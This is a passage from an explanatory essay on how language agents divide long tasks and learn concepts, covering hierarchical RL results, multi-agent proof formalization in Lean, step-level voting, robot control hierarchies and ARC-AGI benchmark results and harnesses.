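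STAC also beat HiPER on WebShop, by 69% to 61%. With Llama-3.2-1B, which learned these tasks poorly, STAC beat HiPER by 52% to 29% on ALFWorld and by 18% to 2% on WebShop. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smaller model from the original HiPER experiments, STAC beat HiPER by only about four points on ALFWorld. All these comparisons used three runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the eight-point gain with Qwen3-0.6B on ALFWorld extends from almost zero to 16 points.

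These results support longer subgoals, but HiPER also did well without them. It beat GiGPO by 24 points even when its subgoals lasted only 1.7 turns on average. In one run, only 1.6% of the agent's output was in a valid format by the end of training, so the software could rarely read its decisions to keep or switch subgoals, yet the agent still succeeded on 81% of tasks. The hierarchy may have helped that agent learn, but the agent evidently no longer needed a working hierarchy to act well.

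### Whether leading models would gain as much

HiPER's advantage did not clearly shrink as models grew. Compared with ordinary PPO, it cut the failure rate on ALFWorld by a factor of almost seven with both model sizes, and on WebShop by a factor of 1.7 with the smaller model and 1.9 with the larger one. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and even the larger model, with 7 billion parameters, is small by current standards. The largest language model in the experiments by Wang and colleagues had 8 billion parameters, and the largest in the STAC experiments had 1.5 billion.

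ALFWorld also leaves little room for a larger model to show an advantage, because HiPER already succeeds on 97% of ALFWorld tasks. In the STAC experiments, an attempt lasts at most 50 turns, while leading agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A high score also doesn't show that a small model has caught up with larger ones in general. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on ALFWorld succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-4o and 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The small model had practised the same kinds of task, while those older models were only prompted.

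Leading models may benefit less from this kind of help, because they can already write, follow and revise a plan without special training for each level. Or they may benefit more, because they attempt tasks so long that a single final reward provides very little information about any one step. To find out, researchers would have to train the same large model with and without separate credit for subgoals, using equal computation, on tasks that take hours or days.

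The closest public example is Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese AI company Moonshot trained with RL to divide work among as many as 100 helper agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a 2026 survey of such training, found no other industrial system whose developers had publicly disclosed using RL to train the agent in charge. Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce its ablations, so outsiders cannot check how much of Kimi's performance comes from training that agent.

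## How agents in use divide up long tasks

Developers can get a language model to work through a long task without training it to use subgoals. They put the model in a harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and a loop in which to act, and the harness often lets one copy of the model give work to others. These systems can look very hierarchical. How much they reveal about the model depends on whether the developers, the user or the model itself decided how to divide the work.

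### Lead agents and helpers

A research assistant that Anthropic described in 2025 uses a common arrangement. A lead agent creates helper agents and gives each one a topic to research. The helpers search the web separately and report back, and the lead agent combines their findings and decides whether more research is needed. The developers set these roles and the user supplies the question, but the model chooses the subtasks.

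On Anthropic's own test of research questions, this system scored 90% higher than a single agent running the same model as the lead agent. But it also used far more tokens, and on a related web-search test, the number of tokens used explained about 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from reading more rather than from how well the system divided the reading.

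Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, suggests that dividing the work also saves memory. A single agent has to keep the overall goal, its place in the plan and the details of the current step in its context at once, so it tends to lose sight of the goal or do the current step badly. In the system Lin describes, from the coding company Cursor, planner agents split up the goal and leave all the coding to worker agents, which do no planning. The number of levels of agents depends on the task.

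Cursor tested this system by having it rebuild the database program SQLite from its documentation. Running Grok 4.5, the system passed 80% of a hidden set of tests after four hours. Cursor's earlier swarm of agents, running the same model, got out of control and had to stop before its second hour. Both systems were swarms, so the comparison shows how much coordination matters, but not how a single agent would have done. Results were about as good when a leading model planned and a cheaper one did the work, which suggests that planning was the harder job.

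Models can create their own hierarchy, though it may not be useful. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes 50 agents that spent three hours in Minecraft with the goal of building a thriving civilization. The agent listed first in their directory became the leader. Others asked it for approval, and it wrote a plan for the colony. The agents cut down nearly all the trees within reach in 90 seconds, then spent the rest of the run in crowded shelters, rationing food. The leader and its plan didn't prevent this, but without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the leader made things worse.

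Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and result. They have more trouble working as equals with no clear hierarchy, so for now developers have good reason to assign the roles themselves.

### The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, dozens of agents running an internal Anthropic model wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive integers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, and the agents had to rewrite the argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

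Their early attempts failed because, as Anthropic reports, they lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, designed for dividing up proofs. It works roughly like this:

1. An agent picks a statement that nobody has proved and writes a proof that relies on smaller statements, some of them also unproved.
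2. Lean checks that the original statement really does follow from the smaller ones.
3. The smaller statements join a shared graph, where any agent can look for one that is ready to work on.
4. Once agents have proved everything a statement relies on, the platform marks that statement as proved too.

The hierarchy was therefore in the tasks, not in the agents' ranks. Any agent could split any statement.

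Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote the one-line statement of the final theorem but no other mathematics or code. Tianyi Peng, who directed the work, occasionally set priorities, such as finishing a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon. Mathematicians had worked out the top levels of the hierarchy decades earlier, and the agents followed a published version of Wiles's proof that divides the argument into major theorems. The agents had to find most of the smaller steps themselves, and the finished proof uses 29,511 theorems. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalize the theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

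The agents were poor at predicting how long a subgoal would take. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's argument would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening. They expected another step to take weeks, but it took two hours and 16 minutes, mainly because an agent had already proved the hard part in a different form. One agent made the opposite mistake, estimating "days" for a lemma that, as written, depended on a result the project had rated at months. Such errors could ruin the plan of an agent that can follow only one route, but dozens of agents could work on several routes at once.

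*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later run with 1,000 agents and a more explicit hierarchy. Anthropic told one lead agent to split the problem and assign the parts, and told the other 999 to expect work from the lead. The agents no longer had Prove2Me or direction from a researcher, and used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. They finished in 28.7 hours with a third as many output tokens.

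This does not show that the hierarchy of roles made the work faster, because the agents also ran a newer model and there were many more of them. They started with 59 intermediate statements to aim for, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas that the earlier run had already proved. The developers set the hierarchy and the main milestones, while the lead and its helpers worked out the finer steps.

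### What people planned and what the proof checker added

People supplied more of the plan in a similar project at the company Axiom Math. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports a complete Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite groups. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Engineers and mathematicians at Axiom directed the agents for 24 days, starting from a blueprint that Cureton, Ilin and colleagues published in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The blueprint sets out 108 milestones and draws on 139 papers and books.

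| | Fermat, 11-day run | Fermat, 1,000-agent run | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 | Dozens |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Lean code | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines | 43.1 million lines |
| What people supplied | The final statement and occasional priorities | 60 statements, 47 proved lemmas and the agents' roles | A blueprint and continuing direction |

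In all three runs, Lean provided a reliable test of whether a subgoal was finished, which most long tasks lack. This makes formal proof nearly ideal for checking and retrying. An agent whose proof fails can write another, and no agent has to trust another's reasoning.

With the checker, agents can also invent intermediate steps without asking anyone, since a pointless lemma wastes time but can't make the final theorem false. Chen and colleagues explain that people need to approve only the goal, the definitions it depends on and the main milestones.

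But Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that found only about 43% of proved statements faithful to their intended meaning. This was less of a danger for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the final statement is short and elementary. Agents usually reviewed one another's statements within the proof before any agent worked on them. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after reasoning through a case. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample before any agent had tried to prove the lemma.

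Checking proofs in Lean also exposed faults in plans made by people. Axiom found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record and had to use a different argument for one major theorem because the published one was flawed. An agent that could only follow the published hierarchy would have got stuck on that theorem.

The agents were much worse at sharing what they had made than at dividing the work. In the 11-day run, about two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeated a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. This was partly because agents on the platform proved each statement in isolation. Cursor's swarms also divided the work well, but Lin describes a related fault in which two planners, unaware of each other, build the same concept in different ways.

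### A million steps without an error

A team can also divide a task into single steps and check each one by voting. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the Tower of Hanoi, the disk puzzle from the experiments on human planning. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading reasoning models of the time could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

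The MAKER system asks a language model for one move at a time. Each call receives the current position and returns a move and the new position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then gives the new position to a fresh call for the next move. It throws out badly formatted answers because bad formatting may be a sign of bad reasoning.

If each call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls agree on the same wrong answer, the vote picks the right answer with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). For a model that is right 99% of the time, this gives:

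| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Requiring a lead of four votes takes only slightly more than four calls per move on average. Voting on long stretches of moves wouldn't work, because the correct answer would hardly ever appear. The same model would get 1,000 moves in a row right only about once in 23,000 attempts. MAKER solved the full puzzle without an error, using relatively small models that were not trained for extended reasoning.

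Few tasks suit this method so well. Every move in the puzzle is of the same kind, and the position of the disks is all the information the next call needs. Correct answers match exactly, so a program can count the votes. Meyerson and colleagues also assumed that somebody had already defined the steps, and left open how a system could find a good division for itself. They acknowledge that a program could solve the puzzle directly, but wanted to test whether language models could carry out a very long task reliably.

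Planning a trip has almost none of these features. A hundred calls to find the best hotel might return 20 different reasonable answers. If the traveller's request gave an ambiguous date, most of the calls might misread it in the same way, and the vote would select the wrong date.

MAKER is also barely hierarchical, with a million small steps and no subgoals between a single move and the finished puzzle. Its success is strong evidence that checking each step can make an unreliable model reliable, but we can learn little from it about whether an agent needs to plan at several levels.

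### Robots with a slow level and a fast level

A robot that cleans a kitchen has to decide what to do next and also send commands to its motors many times per second. Large models are too slow to compute every command from scratch, so many recent robot systems add a faster controller. Examples from 2025 are Helix from Figure, GR00T N1 from Nvidia, Gemini Robotics 1.5 from Google DeepMind and π0.5 from Physical Intelligence.

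| System | Upper level | Lower level | What the upper level sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | Updates 7 to 9 times per second | 200 commands per second | A list of numbers |
| GR00T N1 | Updates 10 times per second | 120 commands per second | Lists of numbers |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | Plans the task and follows its progress | Controls the robot | An instruction in words |
| π0.5 | Names the next subtask | 50 commands per second | A subtask in words |

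The upper levels of Helix and GR00T N1 do less planning than the word "hierarchy" suggests. Each update lasts about a tenth of a second, or 12 to 29 motor commands, which is too short for a subgoal such as "put the plate in the sink". Both systems use two speeds mainly so that a large model can guide fast movements, much as the slow network guided the fast one in the Capture the Flag agents. Faster computers could make this division less necessary.

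In π0.5, by contrast, the upper level chooses subtasks that take several seconds or more. A single model looks at the scene, writes a subtask such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the movements for it. It learned to do this partly from recordings that people divided into labelled subtasks and partly from sessions in which people talked a robot through a job one instruction at a time.

Physical Intelligence tested what this upper level adds by replacing it and having the robot do household jobs, such as putting dishes in a sink. The full model did best, beating even a version in which a person chose the subtasks. The next best automatic version was trained to predict subtasks but wrote none while it acted. A version never trained to predict them did much worse. The worst version used GPT-4, with no training on robot data, to choose the subtasks.

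Much of the benefit therefore came from learning about subtasks rather than from a separate planning step at the moment of action. Similarly, PPO improved when a language model simply wrote down its subgoals. GPT-4's poor result suggests that a planner also has to know what the particular robot can do, though GPT-4 is now old and a newer model might choose better. People supplied the hierarchy through their labels, so the experiment does not show that a robot could have discovered a subtask like "pick up the plate" from its own movements, which was Russell's original worry.

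### Where long tasks still go wrong

Agents do less well on long tasks when nobody has specified exactly what counts as success. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, and none of the models met the standard it expects of an employee. A model can miss that standard for many reasons, such as dividing the job badly, misunderstanding an important idea, or lacking knowledge that colleagues share but have never written down. Lacking that knowledge isn't a failure of hierarchy or concept learning, because a capable new employee would lack it too.

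METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI agents, tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release. The model did well on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, including some that no public model METR had tested before could solve, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks.

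That evaluation took place in June, two months before the 11-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and models have improved since. But the proof is consistent with METR's finding, because the agents that wrote it never had to choose a measure of success. They were given the theorem to prove, and Lean checked whether each proof worked. A research project may have no such test, and an agent can complete every subgoal while working towards the wrong result.

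Misreading an instruction is a failure of understanding, which another level of control wouldn't necessarily fix. Choosing a poor measure of success looks more like a failure at the upper level of a hierarchy, but the agent may already have that level. A model that can write a detailed plan may still have a weak concept of what would make a result useful or convincing. RL may also give it little practice at judging this, because most training tasks come with an automatic check that someone else chose.

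The π0.5 experiment suggests a way to separate these explanations. Researchers could let an experienced person choose the measures and priorities for an open-ended project and leave the rest to the model. If the model then succeeded, its weakness would be in choosing subgoals rather than carrying them out. Next, researchers could have the model make those choices itself, after giving it a few worked examples of good and bad measures from other projects. If it succeeded with the examples, it probably had the necessary structure and lacked the right concept. If it could explain which measures were good but still pursued bad ones over several weeks, the problem would be in how it controls its own work.

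## Tests of concept learning

Success at work tasks is a poor test of whether a model can learn new concepts, because it may already have learned the concepts it needs from text. Researchers have therefore built puzzles and games whose rules the solver has to work out. The best known are the ARC benchmarks, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Language models failed them for years. By the end of 2026 the leading models had nearly solved all three versions, though some of the latest gains came from giving the models a better memory.

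### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because designers can produce skill by building in knowledge or providing enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI Five needed tens of thousands of years of play to master Dota 2. A person who gets nearly as good in ten years has learned far more efficiently, and Chollet identifies intelligence with that efficiency. Much simplified, the measure is the average over many tasks of

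difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

A task is difficult when it differs greatly from anything the learner has met. Chollet defined the quantities in his formula by the lengths of the shortest programs that would do certain jobs. No general method can calculate these lengths, so ARC is a practical substitute for the formula. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet started with Mike Knoop, now runs the benchmarks.

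An ARC puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after", and one or more new grids to complete. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège et al., 2026) describes one with a yellow rectangular outline and some scattered red cells. In the "after" grid, the red cells inside the rectangle have turned green. Suppose the rectangle in the first pair is at the top left and has two red cells inside. The rule could be "turn red cells inside the rectangle green", "turn red cells at the top left green" or "turn two red cells green". In the second pair, the rectangle is at the bottom right, which rules out the top-left rule. In the third pair, it contains four red cells and all of them turn green, which rules out the two-cell rule. The solver then applies the remaining rule to a new grid and has to get every cell right.

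Chollet's puzzles test learning from a few examples. In a puzzle that depends on the concept of "inside", the solver has to notice that the concept matters but doesn't have to invent it. Chollet limited the puzzles to ideas that nearly everyone has from early childhood, such as objects, counting and simple shapes, so that people and machines would start with similar knowledge. But the scores are not adjusted for how much text or how many similar puzzles a model trained on, even though Chollet's formula counts that experience against the model.

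### From near zero to above 90% on the grid puzzles

Language models improved little on ARC-AGI-1, the original set, over four years of growing larger. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on the benchmark's public training puzzles, so some of the gain may come from that training. o3 was also a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers.

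ARC Prize released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Grok 4, one of the best models that summer, scored about 16%, as The Decoder reported. A year later the leading models passed 90%:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | — |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 68% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

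The 2026 figures come from ARC Prize's list of results. ARC Prize also runs a yearly competition in which systems solve hidden puzzles offline on limited hardware. The winning score in 2025 was 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the results of December 4, 2026. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25% and won the Grand Prize.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.2% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an open language model separately write and test programs that turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid. Another agent then inspects the solutions and revises the answers. The method works partly because every puzzle includes worked examples that can be used to check a program. A program that fails on any of them is wrong, much as a proof that Lean rejects is wrong, so an agent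 can discard bad ideas without help. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together rather than to any single component.

Two smaller systems without pretraining give some idea of what it contributes. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network. It searches for the short programs that best compress a puzzle's examples, guided by hand-written detectors for basic patterns. It solved 13% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for about $0.000035 each. Faisal mentions a neural network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 36% on the public leaderboard. The two scores are on different sets of puzzles, and both systems used far less computation than a large model. Still, one system solved some puzzles using built-in concepts and the other did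 so after training on puzzles, while the systems with the highest known scores started from models trained on a great deal of human text.

### Games with no stated rules

In March 2026 ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, at each step the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. Nobody tells it which cells form an object, what the actions do or how to win, so it has to experiment, guess the rules and the goal, and plan.

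Playing these games comes closer to inventing concepts than solving the grid puzzles does, because there are no solved examples and the agent must decide for itself what to treat as an object. A group of cells might be a door, a key, a counter showing how many moves remain, or decoration. The games are still built from the same basic ideas as the puzzles, and ARC Prize tested them on people to make sure they were solvable. An agent therefore needs new combinations of familiar ideas, which is also what Lake and his colleagues meant by building concepts from old parts.

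The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. An agent gets 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than that baseline. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score about 48%.

At the launch no leading model reached 1%. ARC Prize then tested each new generation on games it does not publish:

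| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.5% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize lists the 97.7% without naming the harness, but the scores it lists for the other models come from the more generous one. The ARC-AGI-3 competition had tighter hardware limits, and Tufa Labs won it with 72.6%.

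ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In its notes, Astra described each game's mechanics as logical rules and made up a compact shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. In one game, it recorded which way a hub was pointing and the lengths of several moving parts, then listed which control changed which part.

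Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, took this as vindication. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) also says the key open question is how robust the ability is, and he expects trouble on open-ended real-world tasks. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how Astra acquired the habit. If it emerged from training on varied tasks, it is a striking success for scaling. If OpenAI trained the model on many games of this type, the result is closer to AlphaStar's, where people supplied some of the strategy.

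### What a better memory changed

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% surprised OpenAI, because the same model had settled a long-standing conjecture in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and a few brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

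OpenAI changed both settings. The model kept its reasoning from one action to the next, and when the history grew too long, it wrote a summary (called compaction) instead of losing the beginning. Sol scored 38.3% on the 25 public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as many tokens. The model's weights were the same in both tests.

NVIDIA (2026) reported an even larger gain after connecting the games to AVO, an agent system it had built to speed up code for its chips. AVO keeps a lasting memory of its work and can write and run programs. A separate supervisor monitors the overall search and intervenes when progress stalls. With Claude Opus 5, which scored about 30% by itself, AVO completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%.

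That gap is probably somewhat too large. The 30% matches Opus 5's entry in ARC Prize's list, which gives other models' scores on the unpublished games, so it may come from those games too. They seem to be harder than the public ones, since Sol scored 7.8% on them and 13.3% on the public games. AVO also changed several things at once. Its improvement may come partly from hierarchy, because its supervisor is a simple second level of control, and partly from memory or running code.

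### Memory or concept learning?

Sol's low score with the standard harness was partly due to forgetting concepts it could already learn. Restoring its memory tripled the score without any change to the model, so Sol had a good deal of ability that didn't show with the standard harness. But it still scored only 38%, while GPT-6 Astra scored almost 100% under similar conditions and on games that were probably harder. Astra was also far ahead with the standard harness. Better memory therefore cannot account for the difference between the two models.

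The missing part might have been a method. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema that makes a model first decide which objects and properties make up the state of the game. The model then writes the rules as a program, tests the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and uses the program to plan. With Schema, Sol scored 95% on the public games, compared with 38% with OpenAI's two settings. If a game's score was below 80, Schema replayed it at a higher setting and kept the better result. This inflates the overall score, but is very unlikely to explain the whole 57-point difference. So Sol could represent the right concepts as programs when made to do so.

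A simpler approach seems to work about as well. According to Strands Agents, which provides software for building agents, the PRO-LONG project stored the whole history of a game in a log outside the model, and the model retrieved only the parts it needed. PRO-LONG scored about as well as Schema and another specialised harness, and used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won the competition's top paper prize for a similar idea: having a model write code to search a complete record of what it has seen and done.

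Because a log contains no concepts, a model that plays well with only a log and a way to search it must be working out for itself which things in the log matter. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs similarly credited its progress on ARC-AGI-3 to better underlying models and to letting them see images, and found that hand-made tools made results worse. Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* describes general methods overtaking hand-built ones over decades; here the same pattern appeared within a few months.

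However, memory and concept learning are harder to separate than this suggests. The agent that Strands built on the PRO-LONG idea wrote 734 scripts over 25 games, nearly 30 per game, and a script that predicts what a lever will do is effectively a concept. Access to code let the agent store concepts as well as search its past.

Astra's scores at different settings are also some evidence of a connection. With the standard harness, where the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the harness that kept its reasoning, it scored 98.4% and 98.6% at the same settings. One explanation is that to write a good short note, the model has to think about what is essential in the game. It can get by without doing so when it has its full reasoning at hand. If that is right, the standard harness is the better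 test of concept learning, and the best model scores only 81% on it.

None of these agents changed its weights while it played. Frieder states that they learned a game only through their context and through files in which they recorded confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts. Javed's objection that context changes only a model's state therefore still applies, but these results weaken it, because notes and context were enough to master an unfamiliar game in as few moves as people need. The games are too short to test whether they would also be enough for a craft that takes years to learn.

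### Do models connect puzzles that share a concept?

Someone who understands "inside" can use it to recolour the contents of a box, delete them or count them. A model could solve each of those puzzles without connecting them. Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues created ConceptARC in 2023 to test for such connections. It has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "same and different" and "count". People did much better than the machines of the time. But ten puzzles per concept are few, and since they have been public for years, newer models may have trained on them.

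Mondorf and colleagues replaced them with ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new puzzles. Their program assembles each puzzle from a layout, a selector that picks out certain objects, and an action that changes them. In the yellow-rectangle puzzle, the selector is "red cells inside the rectangle" and the action is "turn green". Changing the selector to "cells above this object" while keeping the action produces a puzzle about a different concept. The researchers checked every puzzle by hand, and a person who had not seen the labels identified the intended concept 97% of the time.

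They tested eight open models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids, and its results varied widely by concept:

| Concept | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|
| Centre | 83% |
| Above and below | 73% |
| Inside and outside | 58% |
| Order | 40% |
| Same and different | 36% |
| Count | 33% |

The model did well on rules about where something was, and badly on rules that required comparing objects. The results may understate its ability to count, because these puzzles show the count in an unusual way, as stripes drawn over the grid.

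Each puzzle has ten test grids, which test whether a model has learned the rule. Qwen solved at least one grid in 93% of puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Mondorf and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to apply a rule consistently. Faulty puzzles are not the main cause, since the models between them solved all ten grids in at least 69% of cases.

If Qwen had a 63% chance on every grid regardless of the puzzle, it would get all ten right in only about 1% of puzzles rather than 23%, so it must have understood the rule well in many puzzles. But a solver that knows the rule perfectly and miscopies a cell in one grid out of 20 would get all ten right in only 60% of puzzles. Some of Qwen's failures are therefore probably mistakes in writing out a large grid, which would disappear if it could write a program to do it.

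The leading commercial models might do much better. Mondorf and colleagues left them out so that others could reproduce the results. Open models of this size are well behind them. Qwen3.8-27B, a later model in the same family, scored 42% on ARC-AGI-2 in August, when GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 92.5%.

A small network trained from scratch makes a useful comparison on efficiency. With 18 million parameters and no text to learn from, it trained on the three worked examples of every puzzle and then solved 18% of the test grids. When the researchers gave it 24 examples per puzzle, it solved 77% of the grids, and all ten in 58% of puzzles, which was better than any of the language models had done with three. So an ordinary network could represent most of these rules. What it lacked was the ability to find a rule from a few examples, which is the ability Chollet's definition rewards. (Like the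 Hierarchical Reasoning Model, it could attempt only puzzles it had trained on.)

### What the models group together

Mondorf and colleagues also recorded Qwen's internal activity just after it had read a puzzle's three examples, and averaged this over eight different sets of examples for the same puzzle. They then measured how often two puzzles with the same label had more similar activity than two with different labels. By chance, this would happen 50% of the time.

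| Label | Qwen3.5-27B, layer 39 | Small network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Action (such as recolour, remove, move) | 73% | 86% |
| Concept (such as inside and outside) | 65% | 71% |
| Layout | 63% | 57% |
| Selector | 58% | 55% |

In Qwen's early layers, puzzles with similar layouts were closest together. Deeper in the network, puzzles were grouped mainly by action, so the representation of "turn the cells inside green" was closer to that of "turn the cells above green" than to that of "remove the cells inside". Appearance alone didn't explain this grouping, because the figure for actions at that depth fell by less than two points when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike.

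Grouping by action is a form of abstraction, because the model treats "recolour" as the same operation across puzzles with different rules, but it is not the form the benchmark's designers had in mind. The weak result for selectors is more informative, since "inside" and "above" belong mainly to the selector. The figure for concepts may even overstate how well the model groups by ideas like these, because half of the 16 concepts, such as "copy" and "move to boundary", are defined by an action.

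Qwen may still have a concept of "inside". The measure compares all of the model's activity, and a concept could affect its answers while occupying only a small part of that activity. Just before the model writes an answer, its activity probably also reflects mainly the action it has to take. People might well sort the puzzles by action too, but nobody has given them the same test. Mondorf and colleagues add that they have shown only a correlation. To test whether the model uses these groupings, they suggest changing its activity to resemble another group's and seeing whether its answer changes to match.

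### TheoryCoder-2, an agent that stores its concepts

Some researchers would rather have an agent write its concepts down where anyone can read them. Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, present TheoryCoder-2, which combines concept learning with hierarchical planning. In an earlier version, people had to write the concepts. The new one learns them as follows:

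1. A language model, GPT-4o, looks at the start of a game and writes a set of abstract actions. Each has a condition for starting and an effect, so "open door" might require a key and result in an open door.
2. The language model writes short tests that check whether a condition such as "door open" is true.
3. The agent makes some random moves, and the language model writes a program that predicts what each basic move does. It corrects the program when a prediction fails.
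4. A standard planning program finds a sequence of abstract actions that reaches the goal.
5. A second planner searches for the basic moves that achieve each abstract action.

The abstract actions closely resemble options. Their starting condition corresponds to the initiation set, and their effect corresponds to the termination condition. The agent reuses these actions in later games.

Ahmed and colleagues ran it on 13 small games and puzzles, arranged so that later ones needed skills from earlier ones. They measured efficiency by the number of tokens each system used. The main rivals were o4-mini, a reasoning model that planned the moves directly, and WorldCoder, which writes a program to predict basic moves but has no abstract actions:

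| Tokens used | TheoryCoder-2 | The same without reuse | o4-mini | WorldCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to unlock a door | 33,116 | 33,116 | 5,705 | 97,938 |
| Three levels that combine earlier skills | 6,943 | 134,917 | 120,724 | 359,905 |
| All 13 tasks | 121,529 | 268,241 | 157,226 | 678,294 |

Reusing stored concepts cut the cost of the three combined levels by about 95%. TheoryCoder-2 was also the only system to solve both the first and third levels, while Ahmed and colleagues report that all agents failed on the second. Without reuse, TheoryCoder-2 cost more to run but still solved tasks, so stored concepts mainly improved its efficiency.

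TheoryCoder-2's whole advantage over o4-mini comes from those three levels. On the other ten tasks, it used about three times as many tokens as o4-mini, because it had to spend tokens on learning concepts that a reasoning model could do without. As with option discovery, the extra work is worthwhile only if what is learned gets reused. TheoryCoder-2 needed no new tokens in three later levels of the game MiniHack, but neither did WorldCoder, so knowing what the basic moves do was enough for those levels.

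Sample efficiency usually means how much experience of the environment a learner needs, so tokens are also an odd way to measure it, and the baseline is old. GPT-6 Astra now writes symbolic rules for games it has never seen, even when no harness requires it to, which weakens the case for a separate concept-writing stage. However, TheoryCoder-2 carries a library of concepts from one game to the next, which the ARC-AGI-3 scores do not measure.

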